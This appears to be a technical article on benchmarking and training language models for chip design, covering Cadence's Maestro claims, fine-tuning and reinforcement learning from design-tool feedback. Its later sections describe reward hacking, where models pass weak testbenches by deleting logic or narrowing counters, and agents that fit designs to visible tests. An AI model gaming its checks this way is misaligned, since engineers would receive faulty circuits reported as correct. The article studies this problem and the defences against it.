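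Two results from 2026 show how much the test method matters. In March, *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) reported that the best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, passed 58.6% of the single-pass problems. Three months later, Yu and colleagues reported 100% on nine CVDP categories with GPT-5.3. Their agent could run the scoring test, read the error messages and try again, for up to 82 rounds in the hardest category. Passing tests after seeing their results is weaker evidence than passing new ones. Yu and colleagues, some of whom also created CVDP, warn that an agent can fit its design to the visible tests, and they call for hidden tests in the final scoring.

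The agent software can raise or lower a model's score. Yubeaton and colleagues also tested models on a set of CVDP problems meant for agents. Kimi K2.5 passed 34% of them when it received all the files at once and 22% when it worked through a basic agent with tools. Better instructions to the agent raised Gemini's score from 42% to 48%, with no change to the model.

Newer benchmarks use larger pieces of engineering work. In *HWE-Bench* (2026), agents have to repair 417 real faults from the histories of six hardware projects. The best agent fixed 70.7% of them overall, with more than 90% fixed on small processor cores but less than 65% on complex chips. Real faults are a more convincing test than invented exercises, though the original fixes are public and could have been in a model's training data.

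DVBench, published in November 2026, is the closest public match to ChipStack's verification work. In each of its 95 tasks, the agent receives a specification and the names of the design's inputs and outputs, but not the RTL. It has to plan the tests and build a complete testbench in UVM, the industry's standard framework. To succeed, the testbench must accept the correct design, catch ten planted faults, reach 90% on four coverage measures and predict the design's outputs exactly. One planted fault makes a queue drop a byte that repeats the previous one, so a test that never writes the same byte twice in a row will miss it.

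GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, completed 20 of the 95 tasks (21%), the best score. The scoring gives no partial credit, so it understates how well the testbenches worked. Every testbench compiled, 95% accepted the correct design, and on average they caught 86% of the planted faults. The runners-up completed 19 and 18 tasks, and gaps of one task are too small to show which system is best.

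Physical design has fewer public tests. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 353 tasks, from textbook questions to complete layouts. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct script in 42% of the tasks for Innovus, Cadence's place-and-route tool, and in 46% of those for the Synopsys equivalent. In about 92% of the failures, the models picked the right command but got its arguments wrong. Cadence wrote Innovus and has its full documentation, so it should be able to train its models to avoid these mistakes. A large part of the 30% could come from correct command syntax, which would be useful but is very different from better engineering judgement.

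A general model can also gain much of this knowledge without any training. On the OpenLayout study's questions about Innovus commands, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 18.9% correctly on its own, 60% when a search program supplied passages from manuals, and 80% inside an agent with skill files written by experienced engineers. The skill files did not change its 63.6% score on timing-analysis questions, which depend more on calculation. The paper's introduction compares the 18.9%, scored on a first attempt, with a score of 84.4% that allowed five attempts, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

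The OpenLayout agents then took the ten designs through the whole layout process. At the end, the three largest broke between 19 and 125 manufacturing rules, and the tiny serial-port controller missed its timing target. The study used a single 28-nanometre manufacturing process and did not check that the layout matches the netlist, so even a clean result in this test is some way short of signoff.

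### A test that would settle the claims

A fair test would start with a public list of tasks and a definition of success for each. The choice of tasks can change the outcome. In a small trial by Zhou and colleagues, three agents all repaired a faulty data converter, but their results differed when they had to write tests for a converter of the same type. The first agent's tests caught all 17 planted faults, the second's caught one, and the third's wrongly flagged the correct design as faulty. Cadence would therefore need to report results for RTL, verification and layout separately, and to include the PPA measurements with any combined score.

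The comparison model should be a named version of one of the strongest models available, running in the same Cadence agent as Maestro with the same tools. The OpenLayout results suggest also testing a third setup, the general model with Cadence's skill files. Without it, nobody could tell whether a gain came from training the model or from giving it better instructions.

All the systems should have the same budget. Zhou and colleagues propose limits on tool runs as well as on time. Their smallest budget allows 40 simulations, ten synthesis or timing runs and three full place-and-route runs within four hours. They also warn that token counts are not directly comparable between agents, which is another reason to use only one agent.

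The designs should be ones Cadence has never used to train or tune its models. Customers could supply recent, unpublished blocks, and an outside group could keep the final tests hidden until the agents had submitted their work. Testing on held-out tasks can change the ranking. In *CWE-bench*, Gemini 4 Argon came first on the public tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 and another model tied for first on the held-out ones.

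Each system should attempt every task several times, and Cadence should publish the full spread of results, including the tasks on which Maestro did worse. The number of tasks matters too. With 95 tasks and one attempt at each, a rise from 50% to 65% is only about twice the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. With about 200 tasks, it would be three times as large as the standard error.

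For customers to check the 5X figure, Cadence would have to report new, cached and output tokens separately, along with their prices, the tool hours and the number of accepted results. Customers could then put their own costs into the formula. If Maestro still clearly outperformed the general model when both used the same skill files, they would have a good reason to pay for a specialized model. If the lead disappeared, they could keep using the general model and get most of the benefit from the skill files.

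## Training a language model for chip design

Skill files and further training can both give a model knowledge of chips, but only training changes the model's parameters. A domain-specialized model is a general model that its developer has trained further on one field. It can use its knowledge of that field on every call, without anyone supplying it.

Suppose an engineer wants a timing tool to check that the eight-byte queue can run at a billion ticks per second. A specialized model may have learned the command in training. A general model can get it from a manual page that a search program adds to the input, or from a skill file that sets out the procedure. The agent can also let the model try a command, read the tool's error message and try again.

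The search may miss the right manual page, and a skill file covers only the jobs its writer foresaw. A tool reports a misspelled command, but a valid command that sets the wrong clock speed produces no error. Manual pages and skill files also take up tokens on every call, but anyone can correct them in a minute, whereas removing a wrong fact from a model's parameters takes more training. Chip design agents can combine training with all of these methods, so its value depends on how much it adds to them.

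### The stages of training

Specialization often starts with continued pretraining. The developer takes a general model and repeats the exercise that produced it, predicting the next token, on manuals, design documents and RTL. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this quantity:

```
loss = − Σ log P(next token | all earlier tokens)
```

If the text is `if (write && !full)`, the loss falls as the model gives `full` a higher probability after the exclamation mark. This stage needs a lot of text, but nobody has to label it.

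Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples, each with a request and a good answer. The request might contain the queue's specification and its faulty code, and the answer would be the corrected code. The formula stays the same, except that the sum covers only the answer's tokens. A few thousand examples can make a difference, but someone has to write or check them.

Preference or reward training, which includes reinforcement learning, needs tasks and a reliable way to judge the model's answers. People may pick the better of two answers, or a program may score each one. In chip design, that program can often be a simulator.

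In *ChipLingo*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about design tools, first on more than 200,000 pages of documentation for over 50 tools and then on about 40,000 question-and-answer pairs. The pairs began as engineers' real exchanges, but many answers were too short or lacked context, so a stronger language model rewrote them. In the final stage, the models learned to use retrieved documents, some of which were deliberately irrelevant or incomplete.

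Cadence calls Maestro's language models "post-trained", and Downing calls them fine-tuned. Neither term makes clear whether Cadence also did continued pretraining on its manuals and code, which would be a natural way to teach a model about Cadence's tools.

### Why chip data is scarce

The internet contains far less RTL than C or Python (Liu, Yang and colleagues, *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, 2026), and much of the public RTL is unusable. For *ACE-RTL* (2026), an Nvidia project, Deng, Yu and colleagues collected about five million files. They kept only 157,000, about 3%, after removing duplicates, machine-generated netlists, files of extreme length, code with syntax errors and anything too similar to the benchmarks. *OpenRTLSet* (2026) reports that about 40% of the 11,000 modules in an older public collection passed through Verilator, an open-source tool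 that translates Verilog into C++, without errors.

Chip companies treat their best designs as trade secrets and seldom publish their RTL, test plans or bug histories. Scripts for commercial design tools are also scarce, because they are useful only to licence holders and often contain details of the design.

Cadence is better placed than most developers to train a chip design model because it has its own manuals, the source code of its tools and the RTL of the circuit blocks it sells. The release, published by Design & Reuse, mentions "curated engineering datasets" but does not describe their contents. Customers' designs would be even more valuable, but Cadence does not own them.

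Developers fill the gap with synthetic data. Deng, Yu and colleagues had language models write new specifications and matching code, using the 157,000 files as starting points. They also had the models remove features from good code or insert faults into it, creating exercises in restoring the features or repairing the faults. For example, a model could turn a correct queue into a debugging exercise by adding the counting fault and describing the symptom.

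This process produced 1.7 million examples. The weak point is the quality check. A language model, rather than a simulator, judged whether each specification matched its code. Examples that scored at least 3 out of 5 stayed in, so some of them may teach the wrong answer.

### Decision models and agent skills

Cadence has not explained the other two parts of the Maestro portfolio, "trained decision models" and "self-improving agent skills", so any description of them is inferred.

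For the queue's layout, a decision model might use the slack on the slowest path, wire congestion and the area in use to score each placement setting. Cadence could train such a model on records of past tool runs, and it could be far smaller than a language model. In GamesBeat's *Cadence unleashes ChipStack AI Super Agent for chip design*, Matt Graham said the company had started using machine learning and reinforcement learning to tune design tools about six years earlier. A decision model could also choose which language model should handle a task.

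The agent software could improve a skill by revising its instructions based on what worked. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) tested a similar method on general agent tasks. One model's average score rose from 34.6% to 40.5% with correct answers to learn from and to 39.4% without them. The method changed only the written context, not the model's parameters. If Cadence's skills work like this, some might help a general model just as much as a Maestro model.

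### What Nemotron contributes

Cadence may have trained one of Nvidia's Nemotron models further for Maestro, or it may offer one unchanged as part of the portfolio.

The strongest candidate for Maestro's base model is Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia says in a post about the model's RTL skills that Cadence supports it in all four of the named Super Agents. It has 550 billion parameters, about 55 billion of them active for any one token, and accepts up to a million tokens at once. Nvidia trained it partly on synthetic RTL exercises made with the ACE-RTL method, so a Maestro model built on it would have had specialist training before Cadence added any of its own.

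Nvidia also compared three open models in the same agent on nine categories of the CVDP benchmark. Nemotron 3 Ultra passed 97.1% of the problems on average, Kimi K2.6 passed 95.2% and GLM 5.2 passed 92.1%. Nemotron used 6,629 tokens per round of corrections and Kimi used 22,579, 3.4 times as many. Nvidia ran this test itself, and a model that uses fewer tokens per round can still use more in total if it needs more rounds. Still, a large part of a fivefold gain in token efficiency could come from the choice of base model.

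According to the ChipStack launch text in I-Connect007, users can customize the open Nemotron models with NeMo, Nvidia's training software. Their rights to use and distribute the models depend on the licence of each release. Nvidia's Open Model License, which covers many earlier Nemotron models, allows commercial use and lets developers distribute modified versions. Cadence has not disclosed the terms for Maestro. A customer's right to use a Cadence-trained model does not necessarily include the right to copy or publish it.

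Siemens and Synopsys use Nemotron 3 Ultra too, so any lasting difference has to come from Cadence's data, its tools and its further training.

### ChipNeMo, an early test

Nvidia tried specializing language models for its own engineering work in *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023). The team started with Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They continued its pretraining on about 24 billion tokens, mostly internal documents and code, then fine-tuned it on about 1,400 chip design examples and a much larger set of general conversations. They also trained the final version on ratings of answers, a form of preference training.

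The 70-billion-parameter model competed with GPT-4, then the leading general model, on three uses:

- Answering engineers' questions. Human judges scored answers to 88 questions on a seven-point scale. ChipNeMo beat GPT-4 with and without retrieved documents, but the documents raised GPT-4's score by 1.68 points and ChipNeMo's by only 0.56, so they narrowed the gap by 1.12 points.
- Writing tool scripts. ChipNeMo wrote more than 70% of simple scripts correctly. GPT-4 scored close to zero with an in-house Nvidia tool, whose commands it had no way of knowing.
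- Summarizing bug reports. GPT-4 won all three parts of this test, which used 30 long reports. Summarizing takes careful reading more than knowledge of chips.

Liu, Ene and colleagues also added about 9,000 chip terms to the model's vocabulary. This reduced the number of tokens needed to represent chip text by only 1.6% to 3.3%, so a better vocabulary is unlikely to explain much of Maestro's 5X figure.

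### The argument for specialization

The case for a product like Maestro rests on four premises:

1. General models lack knowledge that chip design requires.
2. Training supplies this knowledge better than documents and prompts do.
3. The advantage lasts as general models improve.
4. The advantage is worth its cost.

ChipNeMo supported the first two in 2023, at least for private tools. General models have improved enormously since then.

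### Do general models lack the knowledge?

General models still seem to have the gap in knowledge of design tools that ChipNeMo filled. In the 2026 tests of Innovus scripts, they often chose the right command but got its arguments wrong. No model, including Maestro, has information about a customer's unpublished design until the customer supplies it.

For ordinary RTL, the premise looks out of date. Liu, Yang and colleagues, who also work at Nvidia, tested 17 models on 156 VerilogEval problems, with ten attempts at each and no tools. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.8% of its attempts, GPT-5.3 Codex passed 89.0%, and ScaleRTL-32B, the best of three RTL specialists, passed 75.0%. The general models are probably much larger and may have seen these public problems in training, so the test does not isolate the effect of specialization. But a customer choosing between these models for small circuits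 would have little reason to pick the specialist.

### Does training beat documents and prompts?

Comparing a specialist model with its own base model shows the effect of training more clearly. In the same test, ScaleRTL-32B passed on 75.0% of attempts and its base model on 49.0%. The share of attempts that failed to compile fell from 35.7% to 3.0%, while the share that compiled but did the wrong thing rose from 15.3% to 22.0%.

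Liu, Yang and colleagues conclude that such training merely teaches models to write code that compiles. This is a little harsh, because the pass rate rose by 26 percentage points, and code has to compile before it can pass or fail a simulation. But training helped most with mistakes that tools already catch, so it may be less valuable inside an agent. If a model leaves out an `end` in the queue's code, for example, the compiler reports it at once and the agent can have it fixed. The compiler does not catch the counting fault.

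The size of the gain also depends on the test. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives eight scores for the model DeepSeek-Coder before and after RTL fine-tuning. All eight rose, by 3.5 to 14.3 percentage points.

Training does more when its exercises resemble the job. Deng, Yu and colleagues used their 1.7 million examples to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model. They then compared it with general models on four kinds of CVDP problem, counting the share of single attempts that passed:

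| Task | Tuned model | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| Completing code | 39.6% | 37.9% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Writing code from a specification | 49.7% | 49.5% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Modifying code | 65.1% | 43.6% (GPT-5) |
| Repairing faults | 56.0% | 54.3% (GPT-5) |

Only the lead in modifying code is large, and the training set contained many exercises of that type. The other leads are too small to mean much. The repair category has 35 problems, so each problem accounts for almost three percentage points.

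Training can also make a model rely more on memory and less on retrieved pages, as Li, Yu and colleagues found after teaching their models about design tools. This is a serious fault in chip design, because a model that has memorized an old command may repeat it even when the new manual page is in its input. The document exercises in their last training stage reduced the problem. On their own benchmark, their 32-billion-parameter model answered 70.0% of questions about tools correctly, close to the leading commercial models.

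Giving a model documents and skill files is a strong alternative to tuning it, as the OpenLayout results on Innovus commands showed. No public result appears to show a tuned model beating a current frontier model that has the same tools, manuals and skill files.

### Does the advantage last?

Published comparisons suggest that specialised models' advantage over general ones is shrinking, though the studies used different tasks and so do not measure a steady trend. ChipNeMo beat GPT-4 on two of three uses in 2023. *FedChip* (2025) reported that a tuned model did about 77% better than OpenAI's o1, the best of four untuned models from 2024. Early in 2026, the ACE-RTL model had only narrow leads over GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet on three of its four tasks. By June, general models were well ahead of the specialists that Liu, Yang and colleagues tested, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released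 stronger general models.

One reason is that developers of general models can adopt the specialists' methods, as Nvidia did when it trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on the ACE-RTL exercises. Even after that training, Nemotron trailed Kimi K2.6 on one set of problems in Nvidia's tests, passing 65.7% to Kimi's 68.6% when neither used an agent.

Cadence can respond by training a newer base model each time. ChipNeMo offers some support for this approach, since better base models produced better specialists. But Cadence would have to keep working to maintain its advantage. The most durable part of that advantage is probably private knowledge of Cadence's own tools, which other developers can't collect from the internet. A frontier laboratory could acquire similar knowledge of the tools of a Cadence rival through a partnership, as OpenAI may do with Synopsys.

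### Is it worth the cost?

The computing needed for training is cheap. ACE-RTL's model took about 10,000 GPU-hours to train, or $20,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The largest ChipNeMo model took about 21,000 GPU-hours, little more than 1% of what Meta had used to pretrain the model it was based on. Collecting data, testing the model and repeating the work for each new base model probably cost much more.

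Training on chip design can also damage the model's other abilities. *ChipAlign* (Deng, Bai and Ren, 2024) measured how well models follow instructions such as "think step by step and then give your answer". A small version of Llama 3 followed 67.5% of them under strict scoring. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 questions about OpenROAD, an open-source layout tool, it followed 60.0%.

ChipNeMo followed only 27.9% of instructions, compared with 43.2% for Meta's chat version of Llama 2. Chip design training may not have caused the whole gap, because Nvidia started from the version of Llama 2 without chat training. When Liu, Ene and colleagues tried continuing pretraining from the chat version, the resulting model was useless for later tasks.

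In one ChipAlign test, an engineer asked how to build part of a design, and the instructions told the model to rely on the supplied documents. ChipNeMo answered with an option that the documents did not support. A model that makes the same mistake with a signoff tool could waste hours of computing.

Deng, Bai and Ren repaired much of the damage without further training, by merging the parameters of the chip model with those of the chat model. They scaled each layer's parameters to the same length and took a point on the arc between the two:

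```
merged = [sin(λΘ) × chip + sin((1 − λ)Θ) × chat] / sin Θ
```

Here Θ is the angle between the two sets of parameters, and λ sets how close the result is to the chip model. With λ at 0.6, the merged model followed 54.3% of the instructions and kept about the same chip knowledge. The merge took 43 minutes on an ordinary server processor.

*RAFT* (2026) lists other remedies, such as mixing general examples into the training data, limiting how far the parameters can move, and changing only some of them. The last involves a trade-off, because it can also limit what the model learns. ChipNeMo learned much less about chips with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Li, Yu and colleagues got a better balance by freezing the model's lower layers and training part of the rest.

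The investment pays off only if the model does enough work before it is replaced. Suppose one generation costs $2 million, including data and testing, and saves $5 on each accepted result. It would have to produce 400,000 accepted results to break even. A single design team might never reach that number, but a vendor with many customers could. This is a good reason for Cadence to do the basic training itself.

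### Mixing specialists with general models

Cadence's agents use Maestro alongside frontier and open-weight models, so Maestro only has to be better or cheaper than those models at enough steps to justify including it.

In ACE-RTL, for example, the tuned model writes the RTL and a simulator runs it. If a test fails, Claude 4 Sonnet reads the report, works out the likely cause and suggests a fix. The tuned model then tries again, for up to 30 rounds. Ordinary scripts, also with help from Claude, record failed attempts and trigger a fresh start when progress stalls.

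The complete system solved between 81% and 96% of the problems in each of the four categories, while an older agent that used only Claude solved between 45% and 60%. Most of the difference came from the way ACE-RTL works rather than from the tuned model. The system still did well, though less well, when Deng, Yu and colleagues replaced the tuned model with Claude. The agent saw the results of the scoring tests as it worked, so these numbers would probably be lower on a real project.

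An agent needs a way to decide which model gets each task. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as having a specialist model write assertions and a frontier model read specifications. A more flexible system uses a small model, trained on past jobs, to predict which of the larger models will succeed at the lowest cost. A cascade tries the cheap model first, checks its answer with a tool, and calls the expensive model only if the check fails.

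A cascade saves money when

```
p > (small model's cost + check cost) / (large model's cost + check cost)
```

where p is the share of tasks on which the small model passes. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with the small model and $10 with the large one. If a check costs $1, the small model has to pass only 18% of the tasks. If a check costs $40, it has to pass 82%, because every failure wastes an expensive tool run. Small specialists therefore suit RTL and short scripts, which a tool can check in seconds, better than the layout of a large chip. The formula assumes that the check is reliable and that the large model's answer passes.

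Small models can be good enough for narrow jobs. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026) reports that TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, produced valid Verilog syntax more often than the larger models tested and nearly matched an eight-billion-parameter model in simulation. Small models are also easier to run on a customer's own computers. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 64 gigabytes of memory, while Nemotron 3 Ultra needs about 1,100.

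Repeated attempts especially help specialist models. In the VerilogEval test by Liu, Yang and colleagues, about 12% of ScaleRTL's attempts compiled but gave wrong results on problems that it solved in at least one other attempt. With ten attempts per problem and a perfect check for correct answers, its success rate would rise from 75% to between 87% and 90%. That is still slightly below Claude Opus 4.6's rate on single attempts, but ten attempts with a small model may cost less than one with a large model.

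Some tasks should go straight to the strongest model, regardless of cost. For example, if a small model writes the queue's test plan and leaves out simultaneous reads and writes, no check fails, so the cascade never calls the stronger model, which might have included them.

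## Reinforcement learning from design tools

The central idea of the Maestro announcement is that a simulator used to check a model's RTL can also supply the scores for reinforcement learning. In the release published by Design & Reuse, Cadence says its "deterministic solvers" evaluate outputs against "engineering objectives, constraints and ground truth". Nvidia's Tim Costa speaks of "grounding reinforcement learning in feedback from EDA tools".

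Neither company has published the learning algorithm, the reward or the list of tools involved. Public research shows how such training can work, although most of it uses open-source tools and circuits far smaller than commercial ones.

### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward is a score that a program calculates by checking a model's answer against a fixed rule, such as "all the tests pass." An experienced engineer's approval of the code would not count, because a program can't check it against a fixed rule.

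The main attraction of design tools is that they can check designs faster than any team of engineers could. In *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked about 15 designs per second. For a typical clocked circuit, each check compared the design's outputs with those of a reference design 200,000 times.

Researchers have also tried rewards that need no simulator. *Large Language Model for Verilog Generation with Code-Structure-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) scored code by how closely its structure resembled a reference solution, so correct code in an unusual style could score badly. *VERIRL* (2025) used a second model to judge whether the code was correct, and that model can be wrong. A simulator runs the code against tests, so the reward is as reliable as those tests.

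### The training loop

For the eight-byte queue, a typical loop would work like this:

1. The training program gives the model the queue's specification and keeps the testbench hidden.
2. The model makes several attempts, with enough randomness that they differ. If it is running as an agent, it may call tools many times before it submits each one.
3. A compiler checks the syntax, a simulator runs the tests, and a synthesis tool estimates the power, delay and area of the designs that pass.
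4. A short program turns the results into one number for each attempt, the reward.
5. The learning algorithm compares the rewards and adjusts the model's parameters.
6. The program moves on to other tasks and repeats the process, often for hundreds of updates.

The tools stay the same throughout training. An agent can read an error message during an attempt, but the model's update uses only the rewards. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this method doesn't require anyone to write out the correct answer.

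### Four attempts at the queue

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common learning algorithm, scores each attempt relative to the others at the same task. Suppose the reward is 0 if any test fails, and otherwise 1 plus the fraction of area saved compared with a reference design, which is a working but wasteful queue.

| Attempt | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails: the count drops when a read and a write coincide | 0 | −0.99 |
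| 2 | Fails: `full` switches on one byte too late | 0 | −0.99 |
| 3 | Passes, same area as the reference | 1.0 | +0.81 |
| 4 | Passes, 20% smaller than the reference | 1.2 | +1.17 |

The last column comes from this formula:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

The four rewards have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 0.555. The advantage for attempt 4 is therefore (1.2 − 0.55) / 0.555, or 1.17.

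The update gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. It makes the tokens in attempts 3 and 4 more likely, especially those in attempt 4, and the tokens in attempts 1 and 2 less likely. GRPO limits the size of each step. With a typical limit of 20%, raising a token's probability from 50% to 60% improves the training objective, but raising it further does not. A separate penalty helps keep the model close to an earlier version of itself.

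This is a crude way to assign credit. Even if attempt 1 contains only one bad line, the update makes its good lines slightly less likely too. Over many attempts the error tends to even out, because the good lines also appear in designs that pass.

Dividing by the standard deviation has two less obvious effects. First, if all four attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so developers look for tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always. Second, once every attempt passes, small differences in area determine the advantages. If three attempts match the reference and one is 1% smaller, the smaller one gets an advantage of 1.73, more than attempt 4 got for saving 20%. Training therefore keeps pushing a model that has learned to pass the tests to reduce area by any means it can find.

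### Training for correct code

Zhu and colleagues began with a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. They first fine-tuned it on 87,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times larger. They then applied reinforcement learning on about 3,100 problems, excluding those that the fine-tuned model had solved in all five attempts. An answer received a reward of 1 if it had the right format and its code matched the reference design in every simulated comparison, and 0 otherwise.

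The finished model solved 72.9% of the problems in one version of the RTLLM benchmark on its first attempt, 8.1 percentage points more than DeepSeek-R1 itself. Reinforcement learning took about three quarters of the 2,656 GPU-hours, even though it used far fewer problems than fine-tuning. Most of that time went to generating many long answers to each problem.

*VeriReason* (2025) combined supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on testbench results and reported up to 2.8 times as many correct first attempts as its baseline, but that figure includes the effects of both kinds of training. *ChipSeek* (Chen, Chang et al., 2025; first released as ChipSeek-R1) measured them separately. On the harder half of the original VerilogEval benchmark, its seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 27.8% of the problems before any extra training, 34.7% after fine-tuning and 62.2% after reinforcement learning.

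The method works on small models and small circuits. Its benefit to strong models is less clear, because the best general models now solve nearly all of these exercises when they can use tools.

### Training for smaller and faster circuits

Chen and colleagues also rewarded good PPA, in stages. The code must compile before the simulator runs and pass every test before synthesis. Only designs that synthesize are rewarded for power, delay or area. The prompt can prioritize one of the three, and the reward then gives it more weight.

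They tested each stage by removing it. They measured circuit quality by multiplying energy, delay and area, with the benchmark's own designs set to 1 and lower scores being better. The full reward gave a score of 0.81. Without the PPA stage, the score rose to 1.91, while the share of correct first attempts fell only from 71.4% to 70.0%. A model that learns only to pass tests can evidently write correct but wasteful circuits. Without the reward for passing tests, the share of correct first attempts fell by 14.3 percentage points, and the circuits also got worse.

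The model was good at improving arithmetic circuits but weaker on control and memory circuits, such as queues. Chen and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too few of these circuits.

Training on a single PPA score also doesn't reward a model for offering different versions of a circuit, though engineers may want a low-power version for a sensor and a fast one for a server. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward like the one in the queue example, giving a circuit 0 if it fails a test and 1 plus a bonus otherwise. Here the bonus measures how much the circuit adds to the range of good trade-offs among the circuits the model has already produced.

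After ten rounds on 45 RTLLM problems, one model trained this way covered 32.4% of the range found by all the tested methods combined. The same model covered 19.1% without the extra training and 18.0% after training on a single PPA score. With a stronger starting model, the figures were 43.2%, 38.4% and 37.8%. The comparison is not quite even, because the single-score training used a different and larger set of problems, but it provides little evidence that every PPA reward improves coverage.

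### Training agents over many tool calls

A design agent also has to decide which tool to run, what to read and when to stop. *RTL-Interact* (2026) trained one model to write RTL, build its own checks and revise the design using the tools' output. The reward is higher for short checks that succeed, but only if the design is correct. On the CVDP benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter version solved 48.7% of the problems on the first attempt, more than DeepSeek-V3.2, its larger teacher model.

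*BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to what Cadence describes. The agent can take up to 60 turns with its tools. For each task, it writes the RTL and a separate program that describes what the circuit should do. The training program checks both against a hidden reference and gives half a point for each.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO for only 40 updates, using a pool of 540 tasks. On 60 other tasks, the number of RTL designs the model got right on the first attempt rose from 33 to 44, while its median output fell from 98,600 tokens per task to 66,200. The trained model therefore produced roughly twice as many correct designs per token.

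These gains make Cadence's 30% look quite plausible if it compares a trained model with its untrained version. They fall well short of the fivefold gain in token efficiency that Cadence claims, though that figure is a best case and may include savings from the agent software. Some general models did even better without this training. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 53 of the 60 tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra solved 51.

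### Cerebrus, an earlier use of the method

Cerebrus, the optimization software that Cadence launched in 2021, uses reinforcement learning to run the company's tools from synthesis to signoff. It tries different ways of using them, learns from the results, and can apply what it learns on one design to the next. Cadence claimed up to ten times the productivity of a manual approach and up to 20% better PPA.

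Cerebrus adjusts the settings of the design tools. For the eight-byte queue, it might try packing the gates more tightly or increasing the synthesis tool's effort on the slowest path. It does not write Verilog or read a specification. A language model trained on tool feedback learns to produce text, which could be RTL, a testbench or a command, so it has far more options at every step.

One new risk is that a model that writes the RTL can save area by removing a feature. Cerebrus normally can't do this, because synthesis and layout tools are meant to preserve what a circuit does.

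### Is tool feedback "ground truth"?

Like Cadence, Siemens calls its design engines the ground truth for its agents in *self verifying eda ai agents* (2026). This is fair in a narrow sense, because a simulator calculates a circuit's outputs rather than guessing them. But the reward also depends on the tests, the specification and the tool settings.

Whether a design passes can even depend on the computer. *SiliconGym* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a training environment for chip design agents, ran four identical copies of one design at the same time. Three passed, but one failed because the machine they shared ran out of memory. Giving each run a fixed amount of memory makes the scores repeatable, but if that amount is too small, the same design always fails, even though it passes with enough memory.

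### When deleting logic pays

If the queue's testbench never has more than three bytes waiting, a queue that can hold only four bytes will pass every test. It will also be much smaller, because it needs 39 registers instead of 74.

If this queue takes up half the area of the reference, its reward is 1.5. If it replaces attempt 1 in the earlier example, its advantage is +1.02, and the advantage of the best correct queue drops from +1.17 to +0.49. The update now favours the broken design about twice as strongly as the best correct one. The model can learn this shortcut without any intention to cheat, because training reinforces it after the model finds it by chance once or twice.

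AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the job. Zhang and colleagues examined 508 generated designs that had passed simulation. Of these, 54 appeared to save more than 5% of the area, but stricter checks rejected 31 of the 54. For 24 designs, a formal tool found inputs that produced a wrong output. Five relied on starting values that a manufactured chip would not have, and two had the wrong inputs or outputs.

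One rejected design, an audio circuit, replaced the 33-bit counters in its reference design with narrower ones. Its area fell by 34.9%, but its output first went wrong at the 19th step of the formal check.

There are three main remedies, and each leaves a gap.

**Formal equivalence checking** compares a new design with a trusted one mathematically. It returns a proof or a counterexample, whereas simulation only samples the possible inputs (*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, 2026). This suits PPA work well because the original design can serve as the trusted one. But many checks of clocked circuits cover only a limited number of clock ticks, or steps. Of the 23 designs that Zhang and colleagues did not reject, only eight had complete proofs. Another 14 passed a 20-step check, and one check ran out of time. A 20-step check starting from empty would expose the four-byte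 queue, but it would miss a queue that holds 32 bytes instead of 64.

A new design may have no trusted version to compare with. If the trusted version has a fault, the check rejects designs that fix it, as it would reject the repaired queue when compared with the miscounting one. *FormalRTL* (2026) checks designs against C programs, so it doesn't need reference RTL. In the two cases it reports, the generated circuits were generally larger and slower than those of human engineers, so a design proven correct may still have poor PPA.

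Hidden tests stop an agent from reading the expected answers or editing the testbench, but they can still be too weak to catch a faulty design. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) planted faults in the reference designs of the RTLLM v2.0 benchmark and ran the benchmark's own testbenches on them. Of the 46 testbenches Bhadra could assess, 72% caught fewer than 95% of the faults, and three caught none. Two of those three missed an output with its value inverted. Chen et al. and Takeshita et al. both measured their models on this benchmark, so some of the circuits they counted as correct may be faulty.

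Planted faults can show where a testbench is weak, but the share of them it catches is easy to game. Bhadra first certified all 60 testbenches in a new test suite as catching at least 95% of planted faults. After two corrections to the method, only 46 qualified. Some of the other 14 had reached the threshold partly because Bhadra's procedure wrongly excluded faults they had missed.

The model never sees the hidden tests, but every reward carries a little information about what they check. After hundreds of updates, the model may favour designs that satisfy those particular tests, so developers need a second set that plays no part in training.

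**Staged rewards** give no credit for PPA until a design has passed its tests, so a model can't score points with a tiny circuit that plainly doesn't work. The four-byte queue still gets credit because it passes. The size of its reward depends on the weights. *Alpha-RTL* (2026), which trains a model further on the single design it is trying to improve, weights syntax at 0.1, function at 1 and PPA at 10, so a faulty design that passes the tests can score far higher than a correct one.

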